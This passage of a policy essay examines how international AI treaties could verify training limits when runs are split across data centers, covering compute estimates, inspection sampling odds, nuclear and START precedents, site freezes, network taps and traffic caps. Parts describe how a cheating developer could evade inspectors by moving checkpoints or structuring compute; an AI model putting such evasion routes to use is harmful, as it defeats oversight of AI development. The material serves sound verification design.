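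| Run | Tokens | Total FLOP | Grok 4 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 760,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 |
| Marin 535B-A23B (planned) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 |
| Grok 4 | – | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs now use near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B used less than half of the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft would allow.

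Epoch AI argues that the main obstacle to closing this gap is a shortage of pooled chips rather than bandwidth. INTELLECT-1 saved bandwidth only by synchronising every 100 steps and sending 8-bit numbers. Sending a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times as large to be trained over the same links. Developers normally increase the training text in proportion to the model, so this would take about 64 times as much computation. Sending data while training continues could add another factor of four. Together, these changes would bring a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

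The same amount of computation would produce a somewhat worse model. Epoch AI interprets results from Charles and colleagues to mean that going from one replica to eight wastes about a third of the computation. Extending that trend to 10,000 replicas suggests that a run would need six times as much computation for the same result. This estimate is uncertain because the trend is based on only eight replicas, but a sixfold penalty is still small compared with a thousandfold gap.

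Finding enough chips is harder. Epoch AI estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B, the largest it could find, performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, about 300 times fewer than a frontier data center. The run's published batch sizes and timings imply only about 8 × 10^16 with all 20 peers working, or nearly 4,000 times fewer than a frontier data center. At this lower rate, the network would need about 200 years to match Grok 4, but it could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than five months. Volunteer networks would therefore matter under a treaty with a limit that low.

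Epoch AI looked at two precedents to judge how far such networks could grow. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to do a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth around $30 billion, which would pay for AI hardware capable of a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, much faster than frontier runs, but they started out tiny. Even if both trends held, decentralised runs would take about five and a half years from the end of 2025 to catch up, and Epoch AI doesn't expect them to do so this decade.

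### When the developer already owns the chips

A government or a large cloud company can assign its own chips, whereas a volunteer network has to persuade thousands of people to contribute hardware, pay them and check their work. It can also use a few large sites, which keeps the quality penalty small, and lease links of several Gbit/s instead of relying on household connections. So Epoch AI's main reason for doubting decentralised training barely applies to the parties that an international agreement would bind.

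Its estimate puts the world's AI hardware at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with less than 2% of them in the largest single data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the operating total at 10 to 15%, and the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half. Many of the remaining chips are busy with other work or belong to companies that would not cooperate, but a state would need only a small fraction of them.

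Under the same assumptions as the example run, repeating Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 58,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of that world total. These could be split across ten sites of 5,800 each. Nobody has publicly shown a run of that size over ordinary links, and it would use a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The remaining problem is making low-communication training work well at that scale, which a well-funded laboratory could practise on smaller models first.

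Epoch AI expects leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers. That prediction is sound for companies that can build where they like. But if an agreement put inspectors in the largest data centers, a government determined to break it might accept a slower run and a somewhat worse model.

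## What an inspector can learn at one site of several

Suppose eight sites are training the example model and inspectors get into one of them. If they are only allowed to walk around the building and count chips, they will learn little beyond how much hardware is there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor and control AI chips, classes physical inspections as possible today. To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors have to read the code and examine the numbers in the chips' memory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that reading code needs little new technology. But a government would have to agree to show foreigners what may be some of its most sensitive secrets.

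### What a participating site contains

In lockstep and low-communication training, each site normally holds a complete copy of the model. Inspectors with full access would find all trillion parameters, the program that trains them, the site's share of the training text and a way to exchange updates with the other sites. They could run the model there to see what it can do.

A site running DiLoCo usually also stores the shared parameters from the last synchronisation and the outer optimizer's running total, 8 terabytes in the example. Conventional training uses neither, so their presence suggests that other sites are part of the run. But DiLoCo can improve training even with a single replica, and an operator could give that as the reason for using it.

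In Google's decoupled version, the central synchronizer keeps the running total, and it could be in a building with no AI chips. An agreement that let inspectors into only registered chip clusters would then not give them access to the building with the fullest record of the run.

If the developer has split the model's layers among sites, inspectors at one site find only some of the layers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates such runs, in which several small sites hold one replica between them. Inspectors could see that training was under way, and could probably estimate the full model's size from the dimensions of its layers and the settings in the code, but they couldn't test what the model can do.

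| What the developer divides | What one site holds | What inspectors could establish there |
|---|---|---|
| The batch, in lockstep | A complete replica and a share of the text | That training is under way, what the model can do, and which step the run has reached |
| The batch, synchronising rarely | A complete replica, a share of the text and often the last shared parameters | The same, though only approximately for the run's progress if sites work at different speeds |
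| The model's layers | Some of the layers | That training is under way and probably the model's size |
| Reinforcement learning, with answers produced elsewhere | At an answering site, a working model but no gradients | Which model is running and that new versions keep arriving |

### The case against single-site inspection

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s. If all the chips had to be at one site, monitors could concentrate on the few sites that large, but if the developer can use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, monitors have to check much smaller sites too. They argue that a government determined to cheat could easily afford to pay 30% more for such a run, so even modest progress in distributed training might make "very invasive monitoring" necessary. They doubt that an agreement could safely exempt sites with only hundreds of chips.

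Kryś and colleagues worry that training runs could also become harder to detect when developers rent their chips. A customer could divide a run among several cloud providers, none of which would see enough computing to report it. They call this compute structuring, and expect it to be hard to detect unless the providers share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require control over distributed computing in general. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* suggests that multi-site training could undermine laws based on compute thresholds.

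These arguments show that inspectors would have many more places to watch, but a visit to one of those places may still be useful, depending on the rule they are checking.

### Bans

If an agreement bans a training method outright, finding code for that method in use at one site is enough to prove a violation. A site that only produces answers for reinforcement learning may not have that code, since it doesn't adjust the model's parameters.

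A ban above a compute threshold can work in the same way if the threshold is low. MIRI's draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans them at 10^24 FLOP. One of eight equal sites training the example model performs 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so it would pass the approval threshold by itself in a little over three hours. Its share of the finished run would be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the ban threshold. The developer would need more than 60 equal sites to bring each share below the ban threshold, and more than 6,000 to bring each below the approval threshold.

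### Limits on the amount of computing

One site's operation count is much less useful when the limit is higher. Suppose the limit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a run of 10^26 FLOP is split equally across ten sites over 100 days. The run passes the limit on day 20, but each site performs only 10^25 FLOP by the end, half the permitted amount.

An accurate count is also hard to get. H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest of three metering designs against someone determined to cheat. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they can perform more operations than the training run strictly requires. To check a cap on a whole country's computing, inspectors would have to add even a perfect count from one site to the counts from all the others.

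Dividing a run across sites also makes it harder to conclude from one site that no forbidden run is taking place. Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator could account for enough of its chips' time that too little is left for a forbidden run. Suppose each of their 20 sites leaves a tenth of its chip time unexplained. At the speeds assumed for the example run, one site would need 23 days to perform 10^24 FLOP in its unexplained time. All 20 sites together would need little more than a day. An inspector who assumes that a site works alone could therefore clear it wrongly, even with accurate figures.

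### Conditions on permitted training

When an agreement permits a run under conditions, inspectors have to tell which run a site's work belongs to. If the developer has handed over checkpoints from a declared run, inspectors can compare them with the parameters they find at the site. The two should match at the same step in lockstep training, and just after a synchronisation in basic DiLoCo. A match ties the site to the declared run, but the developer would need to explain a mismatch.

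One possible explanation is that the site is only fine-tuning a public model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests for whether two models share an origin or were trained from separate random parameters. Among 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, including 12 that other developers had fine-tuned from it, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. They worked even for a model that had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta had used for the original.

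Some tests of whether two models share an origin are precise but fail if someone has rearranged a model's internal units. A more general test still works in that case and can also compare individual layers, so it might link part of a model at one site to a complete copy found elsewhere. But a shared origin doesn't prove that two sites belong to one run, because two companies that separately fine-tune the same public model would also produce related models.

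Even when inspectors have tied a site to the declared run, they have seen only that site's share of the training. If the text is split equally among eight sites, seven-eighths of it is elsewhere. The other sites could also be using different code, since the developer can combine the sites' updates as long as those updates cover the same parameters. Inspectors can run the agreed safety tests on any complete replica, but they can't confirm from one site that the whole run excluded a forbidden kind of data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that a rule covering every piece of training data may be impossible to verify even with much wider access, because breaking it can take very little computing.

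### Working out the rest of the run

Inspectors may be able to estimate the whole run's computation without visiting the other sites. In lockstep training, every site runs the same sequence of steps, and the software normally records the step number and the size of the full batch. Suppose inspectors arrive halfway through the example run, at step 432,000. At 11.6 million tokens per step, the run has processed five trillion tokens and used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This site has processed an eighth of that text, so counting only its operations would give 3.75 × 10^24 FLOP.

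Sites that synchronise rarely may progress at different speeds, so an inspector at one site needs records of the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes software that routinely keeps such records. Each learner counts its own steps and the tokens it has processed since each part of the model was last updated. It also keeps a vector clock, which lists the latest step it knows each other worker has reached. An inspector could use this list to count the learners and see how far each had got, but would also need their batch sizes to estimate the total FLOP.

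But the developer keeps all these records and could falsify them. Inspectors can test them against the training itself by recomputing a few steps. Given a saved training state and the batches that followed, they should get nearly the same result as the developer. Repeating the whole run is not a useful test because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random parameters end with different, equally valid models.

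Because rounding varies between chips, *OVIG* (2026) allows small differences between honest calculations, though any such allowance leaves some room for cheating. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers fine-tuning, requires the company doing the training to seal its records before the auditor chooses which steps to recompute, so the company can't prepare only those steps.

Storage is another limit. At H = 100, the example run has 8,640 rounds, and saving the full training state after each would take about 121 petabytes at every site, so a developer would probably keep only a small sample of those states.

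Recomputing steps could also show that a site had partners. At each synchronisation in basic DiLoCo, a site's parameters change by an amount that depends on every site's outer gradient. Inspectors could calculate what the change would have been had the site worked alone. If the actual change is different, and the inspectors used the correct settings, the site must have received updates from elsewhere, which would disprove a claim that it was running DiLoCo with a single replica. At H = 100, inspectors at an active site would wait at most 17 minutes for a synchronisation. If the run has paused or moved, they can't observe a synchronisation, though some traces may remain.

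Inspectors might even be able to estimate how many other sites are taking part. If a developer takes a simple average of eight outer gradients that are similar in size and almost at right angles to one another, the average's component along each gradient is about an eighth of that gradient's length. Inspectors who found that ratio at one site could infer that there were about seven others. This follows from the algebra, but it would need testing before anyone relied on it, because compression and unequal weights would distort the estimate.

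### Making the developer explain the whole run

All of this is much easier if the agreement requires developers to keep a full training history. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save a short digital fingerprint of the parameters in their memory at random moments. For each fingerprint, the developer must supply a training transcript containing the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints that led to those parameters. The inspectors and the developer then recompute parts of the training to check that the transcript would have produced the fingerprinted parameters.

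The transcript has to account for how the parameters developed from their random starting values, so it covers the whole run, not just the work done on one chip. A fingerprint from one of ten sites could therefore help prove that a run had reached 10^26 FLOP, even if that site had done only a tenth of the work. This is the best answer I have found to the claim that inspecting one site can't reveal a run's total compute.

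A fingerprint also doesn't prove a violation if it dates from before the run reached its limit, because the developer could still have stopped in time. Shavit therefore promises reliable detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, though inspectors could set their own trigger lower. A developer who refuses to supply a transcript invites suspicion, like a company that refuses an audit.

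This system is not ready to use. It needs chips with secure logging and a computing facility that both sides trust to do the checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it among the methods that still need research. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get around most technical checks until more of that research is done.

Interviews and whistleblower protection seem promising as measures that could start soon. Someone at the site set up the connection to its partner sites and may know where it leads. How much inspectors would learn from interviews depends on how well the staff can lie.

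### From one site to the others

Rahman, who works at MIRI, argues that inspecting even one site can produce evidence that "exposes the broader operation", but also warns that regulators who find a site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run. These claims are compatible because a network address or an invoice may be too weak to prove a violation but good enough to justify the next inspection. Rahman rates challenge inspections as moderately effective against both states and private developers.

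How far an inspector can follow such leads depends on the design of the run. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service, so an inspector at one of them might find the address of the service but not those of the other participants. In Google's system, leads from one learner would point to the synchronizer, and perhaps to another learner that had helped the first recover after a long absence.

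If inspectors know who owns a site, they may not need technical evidence linking it to the others. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. On this view, inspectors could trace a suspicious site to an owner whose other sites are already known.

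The argument is convincing for large commercial runs but weaker for runs near 10^24 FLOP, which need far fewer chips. Heim and Pilz also relied partly on the need for conspicuous new fibre, which low-communication training largely removes. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could make runs harder to follow. Under an international agreement, the owner may also be the government that decides whether to admit inspectors to its other sites, in which case identifying the owner would be easier than getting access to those sites.

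### Finding a run and stopping it

An inspection that proves a violation may do little to stop it. If one of eight equal learners pauses for a visit, the other seven keep training with seven-eighths of the capacity. In Google's simulations of its decoupled system, with eight learners and up to 1.2 million chips, at least one learner was training practically all the time.

Pausing one of eight equal sites for three days delays a 100-day run by only about nine hours. Even if inspectors permanently seal that site at the halfway point, the remaining 50 days of work take 57. The other seven sites still have complete copies of the model.

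Older designs are easier to disrupt. In Streaming DiLoCo, the other sites wait for a missing one until the developer reconfigures the run. If the developer has split the model's layers among sites and trains only one copy of each part, losing a site stops training until another site can load the missing part from a checkpoint. Inspectors can learn less about the model at such a site than at one with a full replica, but closing it disrupts the run more.

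The synchronizer is a more promising target than any one learner. Without it, Google's eight learners could keep training but would gradually diverge into separate models. Because a run can survive the loss of individual sites, Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate visits across the whole suspected network instead of visiting sites one at a time.

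## Inspecting several sites at the same time

Coordinated visits make inspectors more likely to find a run, and enough visits at the same time can leave the run with no site to move to. Finding the run and preventing it from moving both become easier as it uses more sites, although inspectors then see less of it on each visit.

### The odds against a run that stays put

Suppose an agreement lists S sites and a run uses k of them. Inspectors choose m sites at random and arrive at all of them together, without warning. They can choose m sites from S in C(S, m) ways. They miss the run only if all their choices fall among the S − k sites it doesn't use, which can happen in C(S − k, m) ways. The chance that they reach at least one participating site is therefore:

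```
1 − C(S − k, m) / C(S, m)
```

Inspectors visiting two of 20 sites can choose from 190 pairs. If the run uses five sites, 105 of those pairs include none of them, so the chance that at least one visit reaches a site the run uses is 85 in 190, or about 45%. The table gives other cases for 20 sites.

| Sites visited at once | Run at 1 site | Run at 5 sites | Run at 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
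| 2 | 10% | 45% | 76% |
| 5 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 8 | 40% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10 | 50% | 98% | over 99% |

Inspectors who find a single-site run have found all of it. If the run uses ten sites and they visit two, they will probably find some of it, but only a tenth or a fifth of the computation. On average they see m/S of the run, or 10% here, however many sites the developer uses. Spreading is therefore a poor choice if finding one participating site is enough to prove a violation, as it can be under a ban. It makes more sense if inspectors must prove the size of the whole run.

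Nuclear inspectors use almost the same arithmetic to decide how many containers of material to measure. The IAEA's 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* gives the sample size as n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), where N is the number of items, d is the number of falsified items the inspectors want to be able to catch, and β is the chance of missing all of them that they will accept. For 20 sites, a run at five of them and a 10% chance of missing it, the formula gives 7.4 visits, which rounds up to eight. The exact calculation gives seven. For a run at one site, both give 18.

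These odds rest on the large assumption that the list of sites is complete, and they also assume that inspectors always recognise a participating site. If inspectors recognise one only half the time, the 45% chance falls to 24%, and they can't rule out a site after one visit that finds nothing. Clarkson (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, studies a game in which a hider picks one of several boxes and a searcher opens them one at a time. The searcher can overlook the hider, and so may have to search the same box many times. Mathematicians have worked on this game since the 1960s and have solved few cases, even though the hider never moves.

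Stopping a run takes more visits than finding it. *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2017) analyses a searcher who has to find all of several hidden objects, just as inspectors have to find every participating site to close a whole run. If inspectors visit 20 sites in random order and the run stays at five of them, they reach the first participating site after 3.5 visits on average and the last after 17.5. For a run at ten sites, the averages are 1.9 and 19.1.

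The list of possible locations may also be much longer than 20. Rahman simulates training runs on clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents and finds that two clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years, while reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 34 clusters. Suppose intelligence agencies have narrowed the possible locations to 1,000, and inspectors visit 20 of them at random, using all the challenge inspections that MIRI's draft treaty allows in a year. They would have a 4% chance of reaching at least one of the two clusters and about a 50% chance of reaching at least one of the 34. Random visits could work quite well against the larger run, but inspectors would need a tip-off to find the smaller one.

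### When the run can move

If the developer learns which sites the inspectors have chosen and can clear them in time, the chance of catching the run in progress falls to zero. If the developer gets that much warning half the time, the chance falls from 45% to 22%.

How much warning a developer needs to move a run before inspectors arrive depends on how the run is set up. If it is at a single site, the developer must first send the checkpoint elsewhere, which takes about three hours over a 10 Gbit/s link, unless another site already has a recent copy. If the run is spread across sites, one site can usually drop out at once because the others have their own copies of the model. Unannounced inspections therefore work against both kinds of run, while shortening the notice from a day to two hours might catch a single-site run with a slow link but would do little against a spread one.

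The developer still loses computing time by clearing a site unless it has free chips elsewhere. Suppose the example run uses 7,000 H100s, with 1,400 at each of five sites, and inspectors are about to visit one of those five and one other site. If the developer clears the site in the run without replacing its chips, the run slows by a fifth. The 14 sites that are neither in the run nor due for a visit might have 100 free chips each, or 1,400 in all. But a complete replica needs at least 175 H100s, so the developer would have to split each replica it moved between sites.

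Enough simultaneous visits can force the run to slow down even if the developer knows about them in advance. While inspectors are at m sites, only S − m remain available. If that is fewer than the k sites the run uses, the run has to shrink or stop, assuming the remaining sites can't take on larger shares of the work. With 20 sites, inspectors would have to be at 16 of them at once to force this on a five-site run, and at 11 for a ten-site run.

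Those numbers fall quickly if inspectors know which sites have enough spare chips. If only eight of the 20 could spare 1,400 chips, visiting four of them would leave too few for a five-site run. Unannounced visits would also be more likely to find the run. Two random visits among those eight sites would have an 89% chance of including at least one site used by a five-site run, compared with 45% among all 20. A good estimate of each site's spare capacity may therefore help more than several extra inspection teams.

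Inspectors could also reduce that spare capacity by sealing idle chips. Wasil and colleagues regard the IAEA's seals, which carry unique numbers and show signs of tampering, as the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. Seals don't help with chips doing lawful work, but they could stop a developer from keeping chips in reserve for runs moved from other sites.

### Why visits made one after another can all miss

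If one team inspects two sites in turn, the developer can avoid detection by moving the run between visits. Suppose the team visits site A on Monday, while the run is at site B. If the developer moves the run to A on Tuesday, the team finds nothing at B on Wednesday. Two teams inspecting A and B at the same time on Monday would have found the run.

If there are 20 possible sites, one team that visits them all in turn is certain to find a run that stays at one of them. If the run moves to a random site between visits, and the team also chooses at random each time, 20 visits have a 64% chance of finding it. Two such visits have a 9.75% chance, compared with 10% for two simultaneous visits. With only a few visits, simultaneous timing therefore adds little by itself, and its main benefit is that no earlier visit can warn the developer about later ones or show where the run can safely move.

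Arms control treaties have made sequences of visits quite predictable. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an American commentary on START I, explains that a team could not return to the same site during one sequence of inspections. Under that rule, a single-site run could move into the first site the team had left and stay there undetected until the team went home. A sequence of 20 visits would then have a 5% chance of finding it, the same as one visit.

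Inspecting sites one after another also takes a long time. START I inspections normally lasted 24 hours, and the host then had up to 18 hours to take the team directly to its next site. At that pace, one team would need 34 days for 20 sites, not counting briefings and paperwork. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* gave the host 24 hours for the journey. When the team named its first site, it also had to say if it planned a second inspection, but it could keep the second location secret until later.

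START I would have ruled out most simultaneous inspections. Each side could carry out only one routine data check and one suspect-site inspection at a time, but up to ten inspections at once when confirming the initial declarations or checking new facilities. An AI agreement would need to allow at least ten at once. Staffing looks manageable, since START I teams usually had no more than ten members and each side could keep 400 inspectors on its list. Inspecting 20 data centers at once with teams of ten would take 200 people, though they would need different skills from START I inspectors.

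### Keeping visits in reserve

A yearly quota on challenge inspections is a problem for large sweeps. Under MIRI's draft, visiting 20 sites in one day would use up the quota, and the developer would know that no more challenge inspections were coming that year.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic model by Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the other side can count the visits and choose when to break the rules. Suppose there are two weeks, one visit and a violation that takes a week. The developer gains 1 by getting away with it, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 by complying. If the inspector always comes in the same week, the developer breaks the rules in the other week and gains 1. But if the inspector comes in the first week with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second, the developer gains only 1/3 on average. This is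 true whether the developer breaks the rules in the first week or waits and breaks them in the second only if the visit has already been used.

In another version of the paper's model, the inspector can commit to a random strategy, and the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. This is a good argument for never letting a quota run out. An agreement could count a coordinated sweep as one inspection, or let inspectors carry some visits over from one year to the next.

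Dresher's model covers one violation, timed by the developer. A training run lasts much longer, so inspectors get more than one chance to reach it, but the developer can also move it between rounds of visits. If all the sites are alike and moving is free, neither side can do better than choosing sites at random again for each round of unannounced visits. The sampling formula then gives the chance of reaching the run in each round, and inspectors learn nothing from earlier clean visits about where the run is now. Five rounds of two visits have a 95% chance of reaching a five-site run at least once. Ten such rounds have only a 65% chance of reaching a single-site run, although they would be certain to reach one that never moved if inspectors did not repeat sites.

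### How nuclear inspectors deal with borrowing

Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with operators moving material between facilities. Suppose two reactors should each have 100 fuel assemblies in storage, but the operator of one has secretly removed 20. Before an inspection, that operator borrows 20 from the other reactor and returns them afterwards. Inspectors who visit the reactors a week apart count 100 at each, but if they visit both on the same day, they count 100 at one and 80 at the other.

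In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA lists borrowing as an example of concealment and defines simultaneous inspections as the way to detect it. Inspectors visit two or more facilities in a country at the same time or within a short period. The facilities may be of the same type, such as reactors that use the same kind of fuel, or belong to linked stages of the fuel cycle, such as a fuel plant and a reactor.

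At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA can use short notice random inspections instead. The operator reports the plant's operations in near real time, through what the agency calls mailbox declarations, and inspectors arrive on unpredictable dates to check them. Borrowing becomes risky because the operator must account for the material before knowing when inspectors will come. Data center operators could file similar declarations of which jobs their chips were running. A single surprise visit would then test the latest declaration, though inspectors would still need a way to confirm what the jobs were.

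Counting nuclear fuel at several sites simultaneously exposes borrowed assemblies because each assembly can be in only one place, so the total is too low. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an AI checkpoint, which can be in 20 places at once and survives in the other locations if one copy is deleted. Nuclear inspectors are also looking for missing fuel, while data center inspectors would be looking for work that shouldn't be there.

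Simultaneous counts work for chips as they do for fuel assemblies. If an operator had sent 1,000 chips to a secret facility and borrowed 1,000 from a neighbour to cover the gap, counting at both sites at once would reveal the shortage. Checking serial numbers would also reveal it, without requiring simultaneous visits. New START required a unique identifier on every missile and heavy bomber and let inspectors read many of them. Simultaneous visits are a strong check on a country's hardware, but they catch a training run only if it is still at the inspected sites when the inspectors arrive.

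### Freezing all the sites while inspectors travel

A coordinated freeze would remove the developer's chance to react. Every listed site would have to keep its chips and outside links unchanged from the announcement until inspectors had reached the sites they chose. Nobody seems to have worked this out in detail for AI, but START I had a similar rule for mobile missiles.

Under that treaty, restrictions began one hour after the deadline for naming a site. Until the inspectors had arrived and finished their briefing, nothing large enough to be or contain a missile could leave. At a base for road-mobile missiles, the launchers had 24 hours to return to their parking areas. The team then picked one area to inspect. Restrictions continued at the others for six hours after the briefing, so the host could not rearrange launchers once it knew the choice. After an exercise that dispersed launchers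 from several bases, the other side could choose up to 40% of those bases at random for inspection. Inspecting the same share of 20 data centers, which is eight, would give a 95% chance of visiting at least one site of a five-site run that can't move.

An hour's delay is too long for data centers, because a 31 Gbit/s link can move the whole 14-terabyte checkpoint off-site in that time, and a developer can delete the local copy much faster. The freeze would have to begin as soon as the operators heard of it, and equipment already at each site would have to confirm that the operators had complied. The chips would also have to stay powered, because their memory loses its contents without electricity.

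Even an immediate freeze would miss copies that had already left. New START had a similar gap because it exempted vehicles on the roads between separate parts of a facility until they arrived. A freeze would also miss a checkpoint held by an outside storage company, although the run could not progress until the checkpoint reached usable chips.

Under START I, the host had up to nine hours to bring an inspection team to most sites, and the briefing could take another hour. Suppose a freeze lasts nine hours and covers 20 sites with 7,000 H100s each. At the hardware price used earlier and a five-year life, the lost chip time is worth about $900,000. One such freeze a month would stop the sites for 1.2% of the year. A lawful training run could resume where it stopped, but hospitals, banks and other customers would lose any AI service that depended on those sites. Letting services continue would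 weaken the freeze, because a site producing answers for reinforcement learning can look just like one serving customers.

The interruption might be shorter if each site copied the contents of its chips' memory to sealed storage and then resumed work. A site with 7,000 H100s would have 560 terabytes to copy. At the speeds VAST Data found for saving checkpoints, 50 to 200 gigabytes per second, copying that much would take between 47 minutes and about three hours. Inspectors could then examine the sites one after another, since all the copies would date from the same moment. However, they would need to trust the equipment that made the copies, and the copies would contain trade secrets and customers' private data. Governments might find that harder to accept than a nine-hour stoppage.

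Governments would probably also demand exemptions. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes how the United States insisted on a right to exempt air bases temporarily from routine data checks, because it used the same bombers for conventional missions such as those in the Gulf War. The United States had to give a reason but did not have to describe its plans. A government could make an equally good case for exempting a military data center. But if two of the 20 sites were exempt from a freeze, a single-site run could continue at either of them, and a five-site run could keep two-fifths of its capacity.

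## Watching or limiting the links between sites

Sites that share a training run have to exchange data throughout the run, so inspectors could leave equipment on their network links between visits. The equipment could record traffic for inspectors to check later, or cap it at a level that is enough for serving users but makes joint training very slow. Either way, the operator has to cooperate, and inspectors have to know the data center exists.

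### Recording traffic for later checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange, including the small programs that tell the chips what to do. Inspectors would compare the samples with the work the operator had declared and re-run some of that work on chips that both sides had secured.

A tap closer to the chips reveals more but is harder to install. Connections between chips in the same server carry terabytes per second through proprietary hardware, which the makers would have to redesign to add a tap. Taps between servers are more practical but miss what happens inside each server. Traffic between servers still runs at about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the taps could keep only a small sample. Inspectors could not use encrypted traffic unless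 the operator shared the keys. There is also no known way to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway device for the links between a data center and the outside world. It is meant for sites that serve language models to customers, and would work like this:

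1. All traffic in and out passes through the gateway, which computes a hash of each group of packets. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the data.
2. The gateway sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the operator stores the original data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply data that match them.
4. A secure facility repeats the declared work to see whether it produces the same data. The inspectors never see the data themselves.

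If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

Optical splitters give each side a copy of the light in the fibre, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. The operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered the hashes.

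The check can't account for every bit, because repeating a model's work doesn't always reproduce its output exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that up to about 40 Mbit/s could go unverified at a site where 200,000 chips are all serving users at full speed, which is 200 bits per second per chip. If eight sites shared the example run's 7,000 chips, each would have 875 chips and, at that rate, could send up to 0.175 Mbit/s unverified. Sending one update would then take 14 days, even if it were compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's were, while the run needs an update every 17 minutes at H = 100.

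This strongly protects against a site sending out its updates, but the design doesn't limit hidden data coming in. It also can't detect undeclared work whose results stay inside the building, and it assumes that inspectors have ruled out every other route for data. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

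Harack, Trager and colleagues are optimistic about this general approach in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They deliberately assume that training across several sites loses almost no efficiency, so small data centers need checking as well as large ones. They still conclude that countries could verify rules on data center computing after about five years of serious effort, though not with what exists today. They describe one scheme that combines single-purpose verification hardware in data centers with a separate facility, trusted by both sides, that analyses confidential data.

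### Capping traffic between servers

Copies of a model must exchange updates during training but can serve users independently, so a cap on traffic between sites can hinder training across them without anyone reading the traffic.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the traffic needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 1.3 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, so exchanging them every ten seconds requires around 10^11 bytes per second. If 72 chips serve the same model at 10,000 tokens per second each, and each token takes two bytes, they produce only 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second. Training therefore needs nearly 100,000 times as much traffic.

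They tested the idea in a project supervised by a member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They rented two servers, each with two A100 chips, and joined them with a 100 Gbit/s link. They fine-tuned two language models on these servers, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, and ran other models to generate text, images and video. They also trained the larger language model with DiLoCo at H = 500.

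| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 16 to 24 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo | Almost none between synchronisations, then peaks of 1.2 to 1.6 Gbit/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 5.6 Mbit/s |
| Generating text | About 0.08 Mbit/s |

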